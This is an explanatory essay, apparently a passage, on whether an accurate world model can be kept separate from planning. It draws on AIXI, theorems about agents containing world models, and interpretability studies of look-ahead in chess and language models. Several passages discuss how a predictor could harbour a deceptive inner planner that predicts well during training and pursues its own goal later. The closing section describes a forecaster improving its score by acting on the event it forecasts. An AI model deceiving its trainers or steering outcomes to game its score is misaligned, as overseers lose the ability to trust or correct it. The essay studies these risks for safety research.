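# Can an accurate world model be kept separate from planning?

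## World models, planners and what it means to separate them

A world model is a system that gives probabilities for future observations, given past observations and, where relevant, the actions taken. A weather model, for example, takes today's pressures and temperatures and returns a chance of rain tomorrow. A planner is a process that compares possible actions by their predicted results and selects those that serve an objective, as a shipping company does when it routes its vessels around a forecast storm. The company needs the forecast to do this, but producing the forecast did not require planning any routes.

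The distinction matters in AI because some researchers want a very capable system's knowledge without the pursuit of goals that might come with it, so they propose building only the world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) mentions such "passive oracles" among current proposals for AI safety. It is unclear whether a world model would still only predict once it is highly accurate and people consult it about things that matter.

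"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists several kinds of system that go by the name, including dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and systems that generate observations and actions together. For this question, it is more useful to define a world model narrowly, as a probability distribution over future observations, conditional on a history and a course of action. Richens and colleagues likewise exclude internal representations of the present state alone, such as a network's record of the positions of pieces on a board, because these do not give the results of a move. A predictor is a world model that people or programs use to answer questions. It outputs probabilities or samples, and no actions of its own. A policy is a rule that takes a history and a task and returns an action.

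### Twelve numbers and a search

Suppose a clinic can give an infected patient one of three treatments in each of two weeks, and stops as soon as the patient recovers. A predictor supplies these (invented) probabilities of recovery:

| First treatment | Recovery in week 1 | If still ill, recovery in week 2 with A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
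| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Treatment C might be a drug that does little by itself but strips the bacteria of their resistance to A. The table is a complete world model of this very small world. A query is one question put to it, for instance how likely recovery is if the clinic gives C and then, if necessary, A. The answer is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76. Nothing in the table ranks recovery above illness. A planner needs a few more lines:

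```
for each first treatment x in A, B, C:
    for each second treatment y in A, B, C:
        score(x, y) = P(recover | x) + P(ill | x) * P(recover | x, then y)
return the pair with the highest score
```

The loop returns C followed by A. The second-best plan is B followed by A, at 0.70. Treatment A looks best after one week, but no plan that starts with it scores above 0.60. A clinic that picked the treatment with the largest number in the first column would fall 16 percentage points short of the best plan.

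Changing "highest" to "lowest" makes the loop return C followed by C, which scores 0.28 and is the course most likely to leave the patient ill. The table stays the same, because the objective is entirely in the loop. That is probably the best reason to think that prediction and planning can be separated. It is also a reason for worry, because anyone who can query the table can write the four-line loop, or skip it and compare the nine scores by eye. Both are outcome search, which is any procedure that selects actions or texts because of their predicted results, whoever or whatever runs it.

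The four lines don't show how much computation planning can take. Two steps with three treatments make nine sequences, while ten steps with ten treatments make ten billion, and plans that branch on what happens along the way add more. Practical planners therefore sample and prune, and much of the skill in planning is knowing which sequences to skip, which an accurate table does not by itself provide.

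### AIXI

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is the cleanest formal version of "a predictor plus a loop". Hutter (2003) presents it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a combination of two older theories.

One ingredient is Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computer program that could be generating the data. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so shorter programs count for more. Programs whose output contradicts the observations are discarded, and the prediction is a weighted average over the rest. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the scheme a universal, though incomputable, solution to all *passive* prediction problems. The other ingredient is sequential decision theory, from von Neumann and Bellman, which is the mathematics of choosing actions to maximize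 expected total future reward when the probabilities are known.

In Hutter's set-up agent and environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a perception made of an ordinary observation and a reward, a number r. If the true probabilities of the environment are known, the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. They usually are not known, so Hutter puts Solomonoff's distribution in their place, having first generalised it so that each program q takes the agent's actions as input. For a lifetime of m cycles, AIXI is then the policy p that maximises

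Σ over all q of 2^(−length of q) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m, when p acts in q).

The weights on the programs are the predictor, and the maximisation is the planner. *The New AI*, a survey of the same theory, calls the maximisation, when unrolled in time, an expectimax computation. It alternates between averaging over possible observations and maximising over possible actions, as the clinic does when it averages over the first week's result and then picks the better second treatment. Removing the maximisation leaves a working action-conditional Solomonoff predictor, which still predicts rewards in the same way as everything else it predicts.

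Later work describes AIXI in the same two parts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the mixture over environments a "world model" that AIXI uses for planning. The approximations that people can run also keep the two parts distinct. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, in which context tree weighting makes the predictions and a Monte Carlo tree search chooses the actions by sampling possible futures instead of enumerating them.

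AIXI shows that prediction and planning are distinct in principle. It is weaker evidence about machines that anyone could build, because its predictor is incomputable and runs every program, so it never has to select which computations are worth doing. Prediction also depends on planning when AIXI operates, because the predictor learns from the results of actions that the planner chose. A planner with a different objective would have given it a different history to learn from.

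### Competent agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues prove a dependence in one direction: an agent with long-range goals cannot reach general ability without learning how its environment works. This rules out the "model-free" route that some researchers had hoped for, in which an agent learns only good reactions.

Their environment is a controlled Markov process: a set of states, a set of at least two actions, and fixed probabilities P for moving from one state to the next under each action. The states are finite in number, the agent sees them fully, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal along with the history. Goals are sequences of sub-goals ("reach this state, then take that action, then return"), or choices between such sequences, and the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the depth n. The one assumption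 about the agent is competence. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem then states that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 at goal depth 251 yields an estimate within 0.05 of the true probability, as does an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 2,001. Even an agent that performs poorly must carry accurate information about its environment if its goals are long enough. Rare transitions are a partial exception, because the error can be large relative to their very small probability, and an imperfect agent can remain ignorant of them.

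The proof is a procedure for recovering the probabilities from an agent's choices between bets, without looking inside the agent or asking it for a probability. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. An experimenter gives a robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or turn right first and then have it open more than k times. The robot's first turn shows which bet it chose, and the experimenter needs to see nothing else. With k = 5, "more than five" is the better bet (58 per cent against 42), so an optimal robot turns right. With k = 6, "at most six" is better (61 per cent), so it turns left. The switch at k = 6 gives an estimate of 6/20, or 0.30, for the probability that the door opens. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, because near the switch the worse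 bet is not much less likely to succeed. At k = 5, for example, a failure rate of 0.3 would just permit the wrong choice. The bound includes δ to allow for such errors.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the bound uninformative, but the average error of the recovered model was low and fell roughly as 1/√n. This toy environment is far simpler than those of practical interest, but the result suggests that the worst-case premise is stricter than necessary.

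A companion theorem covers agents that optimise only for the next state. No procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind. In the clinic, an agent optimising for one week ahead needs to know only that A beats B and C, not whether A works half the time or nine times in ten.

Several 2026 papers loosen the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to randomised policies, provided the failure rate is below one half. At one half, a policy could choose at random on every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that, for a deterministic agent, goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks as (log n)/n. Cifuentes extends the theorem to partially observed environments too, but notes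 that the goals there refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. The result fails if the goals are stated in terms of observations, because when every state looks the same, an optimal agent need not know anything about how the states follow one another.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles partial observation differently, by trying to recover only the probabilities of future observations under given actions, which is the sense of "world model" used above. The paper assumes low average regret (shortfall from the best possible score) instead of competence on every goal. Yes-or-no bets are not enough to recover the probabilities, because an optimal bettor says yes to both a 60 per cent chance and a 90 per cent chance. Bets against lotteries with known odds are enough. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret δ̄, the mean squared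 error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), so ten lotteries and a perfect bettor give a typical error of 0.05 or less. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task or environment they face, and locates the required information in their memory.

Other work narrows the claim. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the premise cannot hold at every depth at once for a suboptimal deterministic agent that acts only on the current state and goal. For any failure rate short of total failure, the agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The theorem still holds at a fixed depth. But real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so the paper gives a separate bound for each transition, and competence guarantees an accurate model only where the agent is competent. *Affordances Enable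 Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents with a restricted range of intended results, whose policies encode a partial model covering the actions that serve those results.

The theorem shows that competence at goals implies a world model. The converse, that a world model implies competence at goals or the pursuit of them, is false, because the clinic's table is a perfect model with no policy and no objective. Richens and colleagues describe model, goal and policy as a triangle in which any two help to determine the third. Planning goes from a model and a goal to a policy, while their theorem goes from a policy and a goal to a model. A model alone supplies neither a goal nor a policy. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

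The theorem implies that anyone who trains a general agent also gets a predictor inside it, whether or not they want one. They might extract the predictor by offering the agent bets, although an environment with 20 states and 5 actions already has 2,000 probabilities to recover, each requiring its own series of bets. The theorem is not evidence that accurate prediction brings agency with it, and there is no corresponding theorem for someone who starts by building a predictor. The step from predictor to agent may still be short because, as Richens and colleagues observe, an accurate model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective, with no further contact with the environment.

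### Three senses of "separate"

People who call prediction and planning separate can mean three different things, and a system may satisfy one while failing another.

The weakest form of separation is separate code. One component predicts, another maximises, and an engineer could delete the second. AIXI fully meets this standard and is also the textbook case of an unbounded maximiser, so separate code adds little safety unless someone deletes the maximising component. Many current systems lack even this separation. Zhu points out that a policy and a model of dynamics are both conditional distributions drawn from one joint distribution over actions and observations, and that a single network can learn them together. A network trained on clinic records that read "C, still ill, A, recovered" learns how likely recovery is after A. It also learns that doctors give A when C has failed. The second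 prediction is a policy copied from people who planned, and the code does not separate it from the first.

A stricter requirement is separate training signals, where the predictor learns only from prediction error and the results of using its predictions never feed back into it. Suppose the clinic instead adjusted its predictor according to how many patients recovered. If the entry for A after C drifted from 0.70 to 0.99, the loop would choose the same treatments and just as many patients would recover, so nothing would correct the error. A false forecast that frightened patients into finishing their pills would even score higher than a true one. Training only on prediction error removes this pressure towards false forecasts, but the trained network might still contain an inner optimiser, a search process with its own objective that nobody designed.

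In the strictest sense, separation means that no outcome search takes place anywhere in the system, which includes the program around the predictor and the people who consult it. The four-line loop would violate this even if the clinic's table had its own code and a clean training history. This requirement is too strict to want, since a clinic that may not choose treatments by their predicted results has no reason to ask for predictions. It is more sensible to ask where the outcome search happens, how many possibilities it covers, and whether the people responsible for it know that it is there.

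A predictor with its own code and a pure prediction objective can still plan or be used for planning. Training might produce a planner inside it. Because computing time is limited, some process must select what it computes and what it looks up, and may make those selections for the sake of their results. The world it predicts contains planners, including people, and predicting a planner well may involve working out the same plan. Users may condition it on a desired outcome, asking what came before a success, and receive a plan. A program may query it a thousand times in a row and keep the best answer. Publishing a prediction may change the event it is about, in which case selecting a prediction also helps select the outcome.

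## Whether training on prediction error can produce a planner inside the predictor

Training a network on prediction error alone rewards accurate predictions, whether or not a world model or a planner produces them. Engineers might show the network the first half of a surveillance video, compare its guess about the second half with what the camera recorded, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the difference, which they call the loss. Any internal process that guesses well will survive this training. That process could be an accurate model of the building and the people in it, but it might also be an inner optimiser whose goal happened to be served by good guesses.

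Inner optimisers need not be dangerous. A network that predicts a chess master's next move might compare several candidate moves and look for the strongest. The search's objective is only about the game, and it outputs only a probability for each move. The worrying kind of inner optimiser would select predictions for their effects on the world, such as what people do after reading them. Most of the disagreement is about whether training on prediction error could produce that kind.

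### Short programs and fast programs

The argument that training on prediction error could produce a planner starts from the assumption that the learner favors short descriptions. The rules of chess and a procedure for looking ahead fit on two pages, while a list of good replies to every position a master might face would fill more books than exist, so such a learner would take the rules and the search. Similarly, a compact reasoner that works out the details of a scene when it needs them may be much simpler to specify than a detailed model of the scene. Such a reasoner could have almost any objective and still predict well during training, as long as good predictions served that objective at the time, so there may be a great many of these reasoners for each accurate world model.

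A predictor that reasons would still have to store facts in its weights. It trains on millions of videos, but once trained it sees one short clip at a time, and reasoning about that clip can't reveal which floor the canteen is on. Search saves space only on things that can be derived from something shorter, as good chess moves can be derived from the rules, so it would probably use a stored world model rather than replace it.

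Gradient descent, the usual training method, also restricts what can arise. It changes the weights a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so it cannot jump to the shortest program. It finds shallow regularities first, such as that corridors are mostly empty at night. These may grow into something more sophisticated, or they may achieve so much of the possible improvement that replacing them would lower the loss only slightly. A planner would have to develop from such regularities through stages that each lower the loss.

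Speed also counts against such a planner, because working out a world model and then running it takes longer than running a stored one. How much this matters depends on how heavily running time is penalised. Under a measure proposed by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, a program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and lower is better. A program that is 1,000 bits shorter scores better even if it runs 2^999 times as long, so speed hardly matters under this measure. In a neural network, speed can be decisive, because a signal passes through a fixed number of layers and a computation that needs more successive steps than that does not fit. The pressure towards brevity is also weaker than in the idealised argument, since the network has its billions of weights whether or not it needs them. A planner that derives a whole world model within a single pass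 therefore looks unlikely. The limit loosens when a model writes out intermediate reasoning and reads it back, which gives it more computation, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) notes.

### The malign prior

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a parallel argument in 2016 that the universal prior, the initial weighting of programs in Solomonoff's universal predictor, might be "malign". Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to rebut it. The predictor gives weight to every program that reproduces the data so far. Some of these programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes have intelligent inhabitants. Suppose the inhabitants realise that predictors elsewhere may be giving weight to programs like theirs. They could broadcast strings of data that resemble observations from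 important worlds, and by luck some broadcasts would match what a predictor on Earth has seen. The program containing them would then count as an accurate model. At a moment of their choosing, the inhabitants could broadcast a false continuation that served their interests, such as instructions for building an AI that works for them. If a simple universe with ambitious inhabitants takes fewer bits to specify than our universe plus the position of the predictor's camera in it, the predictor would favour the broadcasters' program and predict the false continuation.

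In their rebuttal, Cohen and Hutter count the bits each explanation needs. The broadcasters have to pick out Earth among all the important worlds, which takes k bits, and the right place to observe it from, which takes m. Any other explanation of the data needs those k + m bits too. Specifying the inhabitants, their universe and their decision to broadcast takes another b bits. A rival program could skip the inhabitants and sample directly from the same collection of important worlds, which takes d bits. The totals are b + k + m and d + k + m, so the broadcasters dominate only if b is smaller than d. If b is larger by just 30 bits, they get about a billionth of the rival's weight.

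Cohen and Hutter claim that d is smaller, but they do not prove it. "Important and exploitable world" has no known short definition, and a short program with an enormous running time might arrive at the concept by evolving beings who care about it. Cohen and Hutter also point out that if broadcasters were the simplest explanation of a predictor's data, people should believe the same about their own observations, which few will accept. They say Christiano himself considers it possible, but not likely, that the argument is correct for the systems people will build.

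Solomonoff induction is a weak analogy for gradient descent. It considers all programs at once and ignores how long they take, so a program can simulate a universe for billions of years before its first output without being penalised. A network with a hundred layers cannot run such a program. Gradient descent also adjusts a single set of weights, so even if the simulated civilisation had a short description, training could reach it only through a series of small improvements.

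The worry may also arise when a very capable predictor reasons about where its data come from. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the simplest way for it to do this is to consider every possible source, including simulations. If it concluded that it was in a simulation, it would predict whatever the simulators were likely to show it next, a problem the researchers call anthropic capture. Training would not have built a planner inside the predictor, but its predictions would still depend on the plans of the simulators it imagined.

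### How simple is the goal of predicting?

If a network contains a planner with a goal other than prediction, the planner must still predict well to survive training. Hubinger and colleagues think the main way it could do so is deception, in which it predicts accurately during training to stay in existence and pursues its own goal later. They call this deceptive alignment, and they argue that prediction is the training objective least likely to lead to it.

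They argue that deception becomes more likely when the intended goal is complicated. In one scenario, the network learns rough substitutes for the goal early on, and its understanding of the world advances beyond them before training has corrected them. In another, training favours the simplest model overall, which is a planner with a very simple long-term goal, because it need not store the complicated intended one. Even for a system with a perfect world model, "satisfy human preferences" takes many bits to specify, because something has to determine what counts as a preference, whereas "give a high probability to whatever comes next" takes almost none. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, which a deceptive planner must also do.

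A predictor also needs a rule for how the world produces its data, which Hubinger and colleagues call its "camera" even when the data are text. Suppose new software at the clinic starts to mark every file "recovered" after two weeks. A predictor trained on the old files could go on predicting what a doctor would have entered, or it could predict what the software will enter. Both rules fit the old files, so the network must contain further information that picks one. A planner seeking influence would not need that information, because it could choose in each case whichever reading served its goal, so deception may be the shorter solution here. But the planner needs its own rule for judging how far any state of the world meets its goal. Which solution is shorter therefore depends on the lengths of these two rules, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting data as straightforwardly as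 possible to keep the predictor's rule short. Nobody has measured either length, so the argument gives no probability of deception. The designers of Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals, have tried to bound the probability of a dangerous predictor by other means.

A deceptive planner must also care about the future and have some understanding that it is being trained. Predicting the next word does not directly reward either, but it does reward some of the ingredients. Knowing how laboratories collect text improves predictions slightly, and predicting people requires machinery for representing long-term plans. Hubinger and colleagues worry that further training could repurpose this machinery. They worry especially about fine-tuning by reinforcement, in which the network produces text and people or programs score it. A network that only has to sound like one helpful character can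 keep that character's planning and drop everything else about the character. They still consider prediction the easiest case they know of for inner alignment (getting a system's own objective to match the one it was trained on).

### What the training signal rewards

Hubinger and colleagues compare finished networks, while Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, looks at what each training step reinforces. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he considers a predictive world model that is one component of a larger agent. He expects the whole agent to be dangerous by default, and asks only whether the predictive component adds a danger of its own.

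He first observes that most "predictive" training is about the past, and he calls this postdiction. When a language model guesses the next word of a document, somebody has already written that word. The guess cannot change it, so training cannot reward a guess for making itself true. This protection fails when the answers are not fixed in advance, for example if traders secretly act on a model's forecasts of a share price while the model is still learning to predict it.

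He next considers row-hammer, a fault in some memory chips where reading one row very rapidly flips bits in the row beside it. Suppose a pattern of calculation inside a network happened to flip bits in the stored answers, so that a wrong guess looked right. Training by trial and error would keep and refine the pattern, because it reinforces anything that lowers the recorded loss. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, calculates how each weight affects the loss through the intended arithmetic alone. The flipped bits are not part of that arithmetic, so backpropagation does not reinforce the pattern, and later updates are as likely to erase it as to keep it.

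This seems right about the gradient, but engineers also select by trial and error when they train several versions of a network and keep the one with the best test score. Choosing among a few dozen versions exerts far less selection pressure than millions of gradient updates, but a version that had corrupted its own test would win the comparison. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning brings trial and error into the updates themselves.

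Byrnes's argument centres on a distinction between two kinds of processing. Each step of a running program has effects inside the computation, which would be the same if the computer were cut off from the world, and it may also have effects that pass through the outside world. Processing is "4th-wall-breaking" if anticipated outside effects make any step more likely to happen, and "within-universe" otherwise. The chess predictor that compares candidate moves is within-universe, because it compares them only to calculate its output probabilities.

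Byrnes thinks that inner optimisers of the within-universe kind are more or less inevitable, and harmless. If such an optimiser searches using a slightly wrong criterion, the predictions will be poor until training corrects it. He doubts that training would produce the 4th-wall-breaking kind, because a small amount of such processing does not reduce the loss, so there is no gradient towards more of it. He calls this a hunch and offers counterexamples. Some people take seriously the idea that they live in a simulation and occasionally try to influence whoever runs it. If they are right, their brains developed this kind of processing without any pressure to do so. A predictor that modelled such a person in enough detail might reproduce the attempt.

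A commenter on the essay objected that deception can appear without being rewarded, since training might find it just because it is the simplest solution. Byrnes replied that a network that cannot plan in the real world at all should be even simpler, and equally good at guessing words that somebody has already written. The commenter answered that real-world planning results from modelling the world and searching over strategies, both of which good prediction requires, so it is not a separate addition to a network. Byrnes tentatively disagreed.

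The clinic example suggests that the commenter is right about the search itself, which took four lines. But those lines also needed an objective and a list of treatments the clinic could give. An inner planner would need an equivalent to these, a model of how its own internal steps affect the world. Cohen and Hutter ask where the planner could have got such a model.

### What a subagent could learn about its own effects

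Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to, that whatever makes those decisions must have accurate prediction as its goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with control over the world's resources. In response, Cohen and Hutter grant that a predictor of human behaviour might contain such a "subagent", but claim that it would have no idea that it could affect anything outside the computation.

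A subagent that chooses between actions needs a model that predicts their consequences. In what Cohen and Hutter call Model N, the actions affect only later steps of the computation and the accuracy score it produces. In Model M, the actions change the physical state of a computer on Earth, which may affect everything else. Engineers build computers to keep calculations from leaking into their surroundings, so both models fit the subagent's experience equally well until the first leak. Model N is simpler, and a subagent that relies on it has no reason to look for leaks, so it is unlikely to cause the first one on purpose.

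A predictor of human behaviour already needs a detailed model of Earth, including the computer in question, but Model M also needs a rule that ties the actions under consideration to the states of one particular machine. Cohen and Hutter argue that a model of Earth covers what the computer actually does, while a chooser needs to know what would follow from each action it might take. Similarly, a complete film of a car journey shows where the car went after every turn of the wheel, but does not identify the wheel as something the viewer controls.

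The weak point is how much longer this rule makes Model M. Cohen and Hutter call Model M much more complex, but the rule might be short for a system that already knows a great deal about computers. If it added 20 bits, Model N would start out about a million times more probable, and 20 bits of evidence for Model M would cancel that advantage. A fixed archive of human writing may never supply that evidence, but training would supply it if the system's published outputs appeared in later training data, or if fine-tuning scored its outputs by what readers did next. The data would then begin to show how the system's internal steps affect the outside world, and Model M explains those effects better.

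Cohen and Hutter make a separate argument against deceptive alignment. A deceptive network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do, or it could not predict well in training. During training, the scheming part only passes that prediction on. A constant would do the same job, so gradient updates should gradually remove the scheming part or repurpose it to improve the predictions. Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument is not conclusive. It is most convincing in the case they start with, where the two parts are separate. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the same machinery could both represent human plans and produce the network's own. In that case, training that preserved one function would preserve the other.

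### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

Researchers can check part of this by looking inside networks, and the clearest results come from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. They left out the engine's explicit tree search and kept only its 15-layer policy network, which takes in a single position and returns a probability for each legal move in one pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected the 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller version did not.

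They then ran the network on a puzzle and on a near-copy with a small change, such as an extra piece. They transplanted the internal values for one square of the board from the second run into the first, and measured how far the winning move's probability fell. The effect was unexpectedly large for the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Transplanting that square in layer 10 cut the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, leaving aside the altered square and the target of the immediate move. A simple probe (a small model trained to read information from a network) recovered the player's following move with 92 per cent accuracy. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back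 to the earlier one's. Deleting a single number in it, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without any search in its code. It does not show how often Leela does so, because look-ahead was especially likely to help in the puzzles tested. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. At 30 legal moves a turn, there are about 22 billion lines of that length, so it can follow only a tiny fraction of them. Look-ahead also does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the experiments on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and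 attributes the failures to learned priors that override the look-ahead.

Thomas Bush and colleagues found something similar in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of the agent's internal states encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve a level, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025).

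Neither network learned from prediction alone. The Sokoban agent learned by reinforcement, from rewards for solving levels. Leela learned from games against itself using the AlphaZero method, which trains the policy network towards the moves that an explicit search ranked highest. Planning could help both networks do better in training, so they are evidence that gradient descent can build a planner when planning helps, but much weaker evidence about what it builds in a network trained only to predict.

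Sequence models trained only on the written records of games are closer to the case in question. Some studies have found representations of the board inside these models, which were never given one. Such a representation is not yet a world model by the definition used here, and it is much further from being a planner. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) describe a continuing debate over transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Some studies report that an understanding of the world emerges in them, while others report that this understanding is incoherent. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues suggest that the incoherence arises because a transformer can look back at every earlier word or move, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a compact state that it updates by consistent rules. Training on prediction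 error therefore does not guarantee a coherent world model, let alone an agent that uses one.

### Planning the next words

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report "planning" in language models, meaning that a model settles on a later word and chooses the words before it to fit. Human writers do this too, so doing the same can help a model predict human text accurately, and the goal of this planning is limited to the text. To plan effects in the world, a model would have to represent something like a reader's decision to send money, and choose its words because they lead to that decision. These studies did not look for that kind of planning.

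The best-known case of planning in a language model comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a rhyming couplet. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model had internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Haiku also had a good deal of training beyond prediction, so we can't tell from this result which part of its training produced the ability.

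Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test. A network's representation of a future word must cause that word, and must also shape the words in between so that the later one fits. Reading the future word out of the network is not enough, since a probe could also read future numbers out of a model that only counts in twos. They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct only because "accountant" is coming. The 14-billion model produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the larger models worse at these cases, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures. There was much less evidence of planning over longer distances.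 On 985 opening lines of couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often had a rhyme ready early, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

These models were also instruction-tuned, meaning they were further trained to follow requests. Scale does not seem to be the whole explanation either. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) traces where planning information sits in a network and concludes that a distinct planning site forms only with particular combinations of size and architecture.

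Two studies bear more directly on prediction alone. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time with models trained to predict several at once. They compressed the networks' internal states into short codes and measured how much information the codes from before an answer shared with those from later in it. The early states carried information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required foresight, as in finding a path through a graph, but mostly did not when only local grammar mattered. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them only modestly less short-sighted. The early states also carried information about correct answers the model did not go on to give. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat shared information as a direct measure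 of planning, and it would not pass Hanna and Ameisen's causal test.

Nainani and colleagues applied a causal test to two versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model: a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned one. They counted a feature as planning if it pointed to a later token and if suppressing it changed the next token, removed the later one, and changed something in between. On the couplet that Haiku had planned, the tuned Gemma improvised, reaching "habit" only at the last step. Of 60 short programming tasks chosen because the tuned version solved them, they could classify its method in 24. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11.

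The base version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It also planned, but sometimes badly. One task asks for the n-th tetrahedral number, given by n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. As the tuned model wrote the opening bracket, a feature for the "2" in the last factor was already active, and without that feature the model switched to a different method. The base model also represented the "2" in advance, along with a competing minus sign that led it to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning refined a planning ability that the base model had already learned from predicting text. The sample is small, and the plans extend a few tokens ahead within a line or two of code.

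## The choices a predictor makes about what to compute and look up

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument starts from the premise that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to. This is hard to dispute for any question that takes more than a single pass through a network. Suppose a forecaster must estimate the chance of a storm in each of a hundred regions but only has the computing time to simulate five of them in fine detail. The forecaster then has to choose which five to simulate.

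A predictor can work out the value of each simulation in advance. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, so that 30 per cent of the events given a 30 per cent chance do happen, the expected score for a probability p is p(1 − p). A forecast of a 50 per cent chance of a storm in one region therefore has an expected score of 0.25. If a detailed simulation would move that forecast to either 90 or 10 per cent, the expected score falls to 0.09, an improvement of 0.16. In another region, with a 2 per cent chance, a simulation might move the forecast to 1 or 3 per cent, which improves the expected score by 0.0001, or 1,600 times less than the first simulation.

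Whatever ranks the regions this way is a planner, though its actions are only calculations and its objective is to reduce the error on one set of forecasts. It could be a trained network instead of an explicit ranking. Engineers could reinforce the network according to how much each simulation it picked improved the forecast, and it would probably learn to simulate clouds near a weather front rather than clouds above a calm sea. It would not need any information about how ships respond to storm warnings.

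Some hard predictions don't need even this much planning. A weather model can run the same calculations at every point on a grid, though some of that work is wasted. *TFRBench* (2026) compares language models' direct forecasts of numerical series with forecasts guided by written reasoning that a verifier had approved. The reasoning helped, but specialised time-series models were still the most accurate. Searching for relevant events also worked much better for company shares than for solar power or road traffic, where the useful details, such as the thickness of passing cloud, rarely appear in text. Planning what to compute and look up is therefore hard to avoid only when there are far more useful calculations and facts than the predictor can handle. Questions about politics are usually like this, and so are questions about what a researcher will have worked out after two weeks of thought.

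### From choosing calculations to choosing effects

As long as the chooser's actions are calculations on an isolated computer, Cohen and Hutter's Model N, in which actions have no effects outside the computation, is adequate. Fetching a page from a stored archive has almost no outside effects either. But a request to a live website reaches somebody's server, and a question to an official may prompt the official to do something. These side effects may play no part in the chooser's choices at first, but they could give it evidence that its actions change things outside the computer, which Cohen and Hutter think it would otherwise lack.

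The side effects begin to matter when the system is rewarded for later accuracy. Suppose the question is whether a ministry will publish some delayed figures by Friday, and the forecaster starts at 50 per cent. These numbers are invented:

| Action | Forecast afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Read the ministry's past release dates | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.16 |
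| Telephone the press office, which reminds it to publish | 0.95 | 0.05 |

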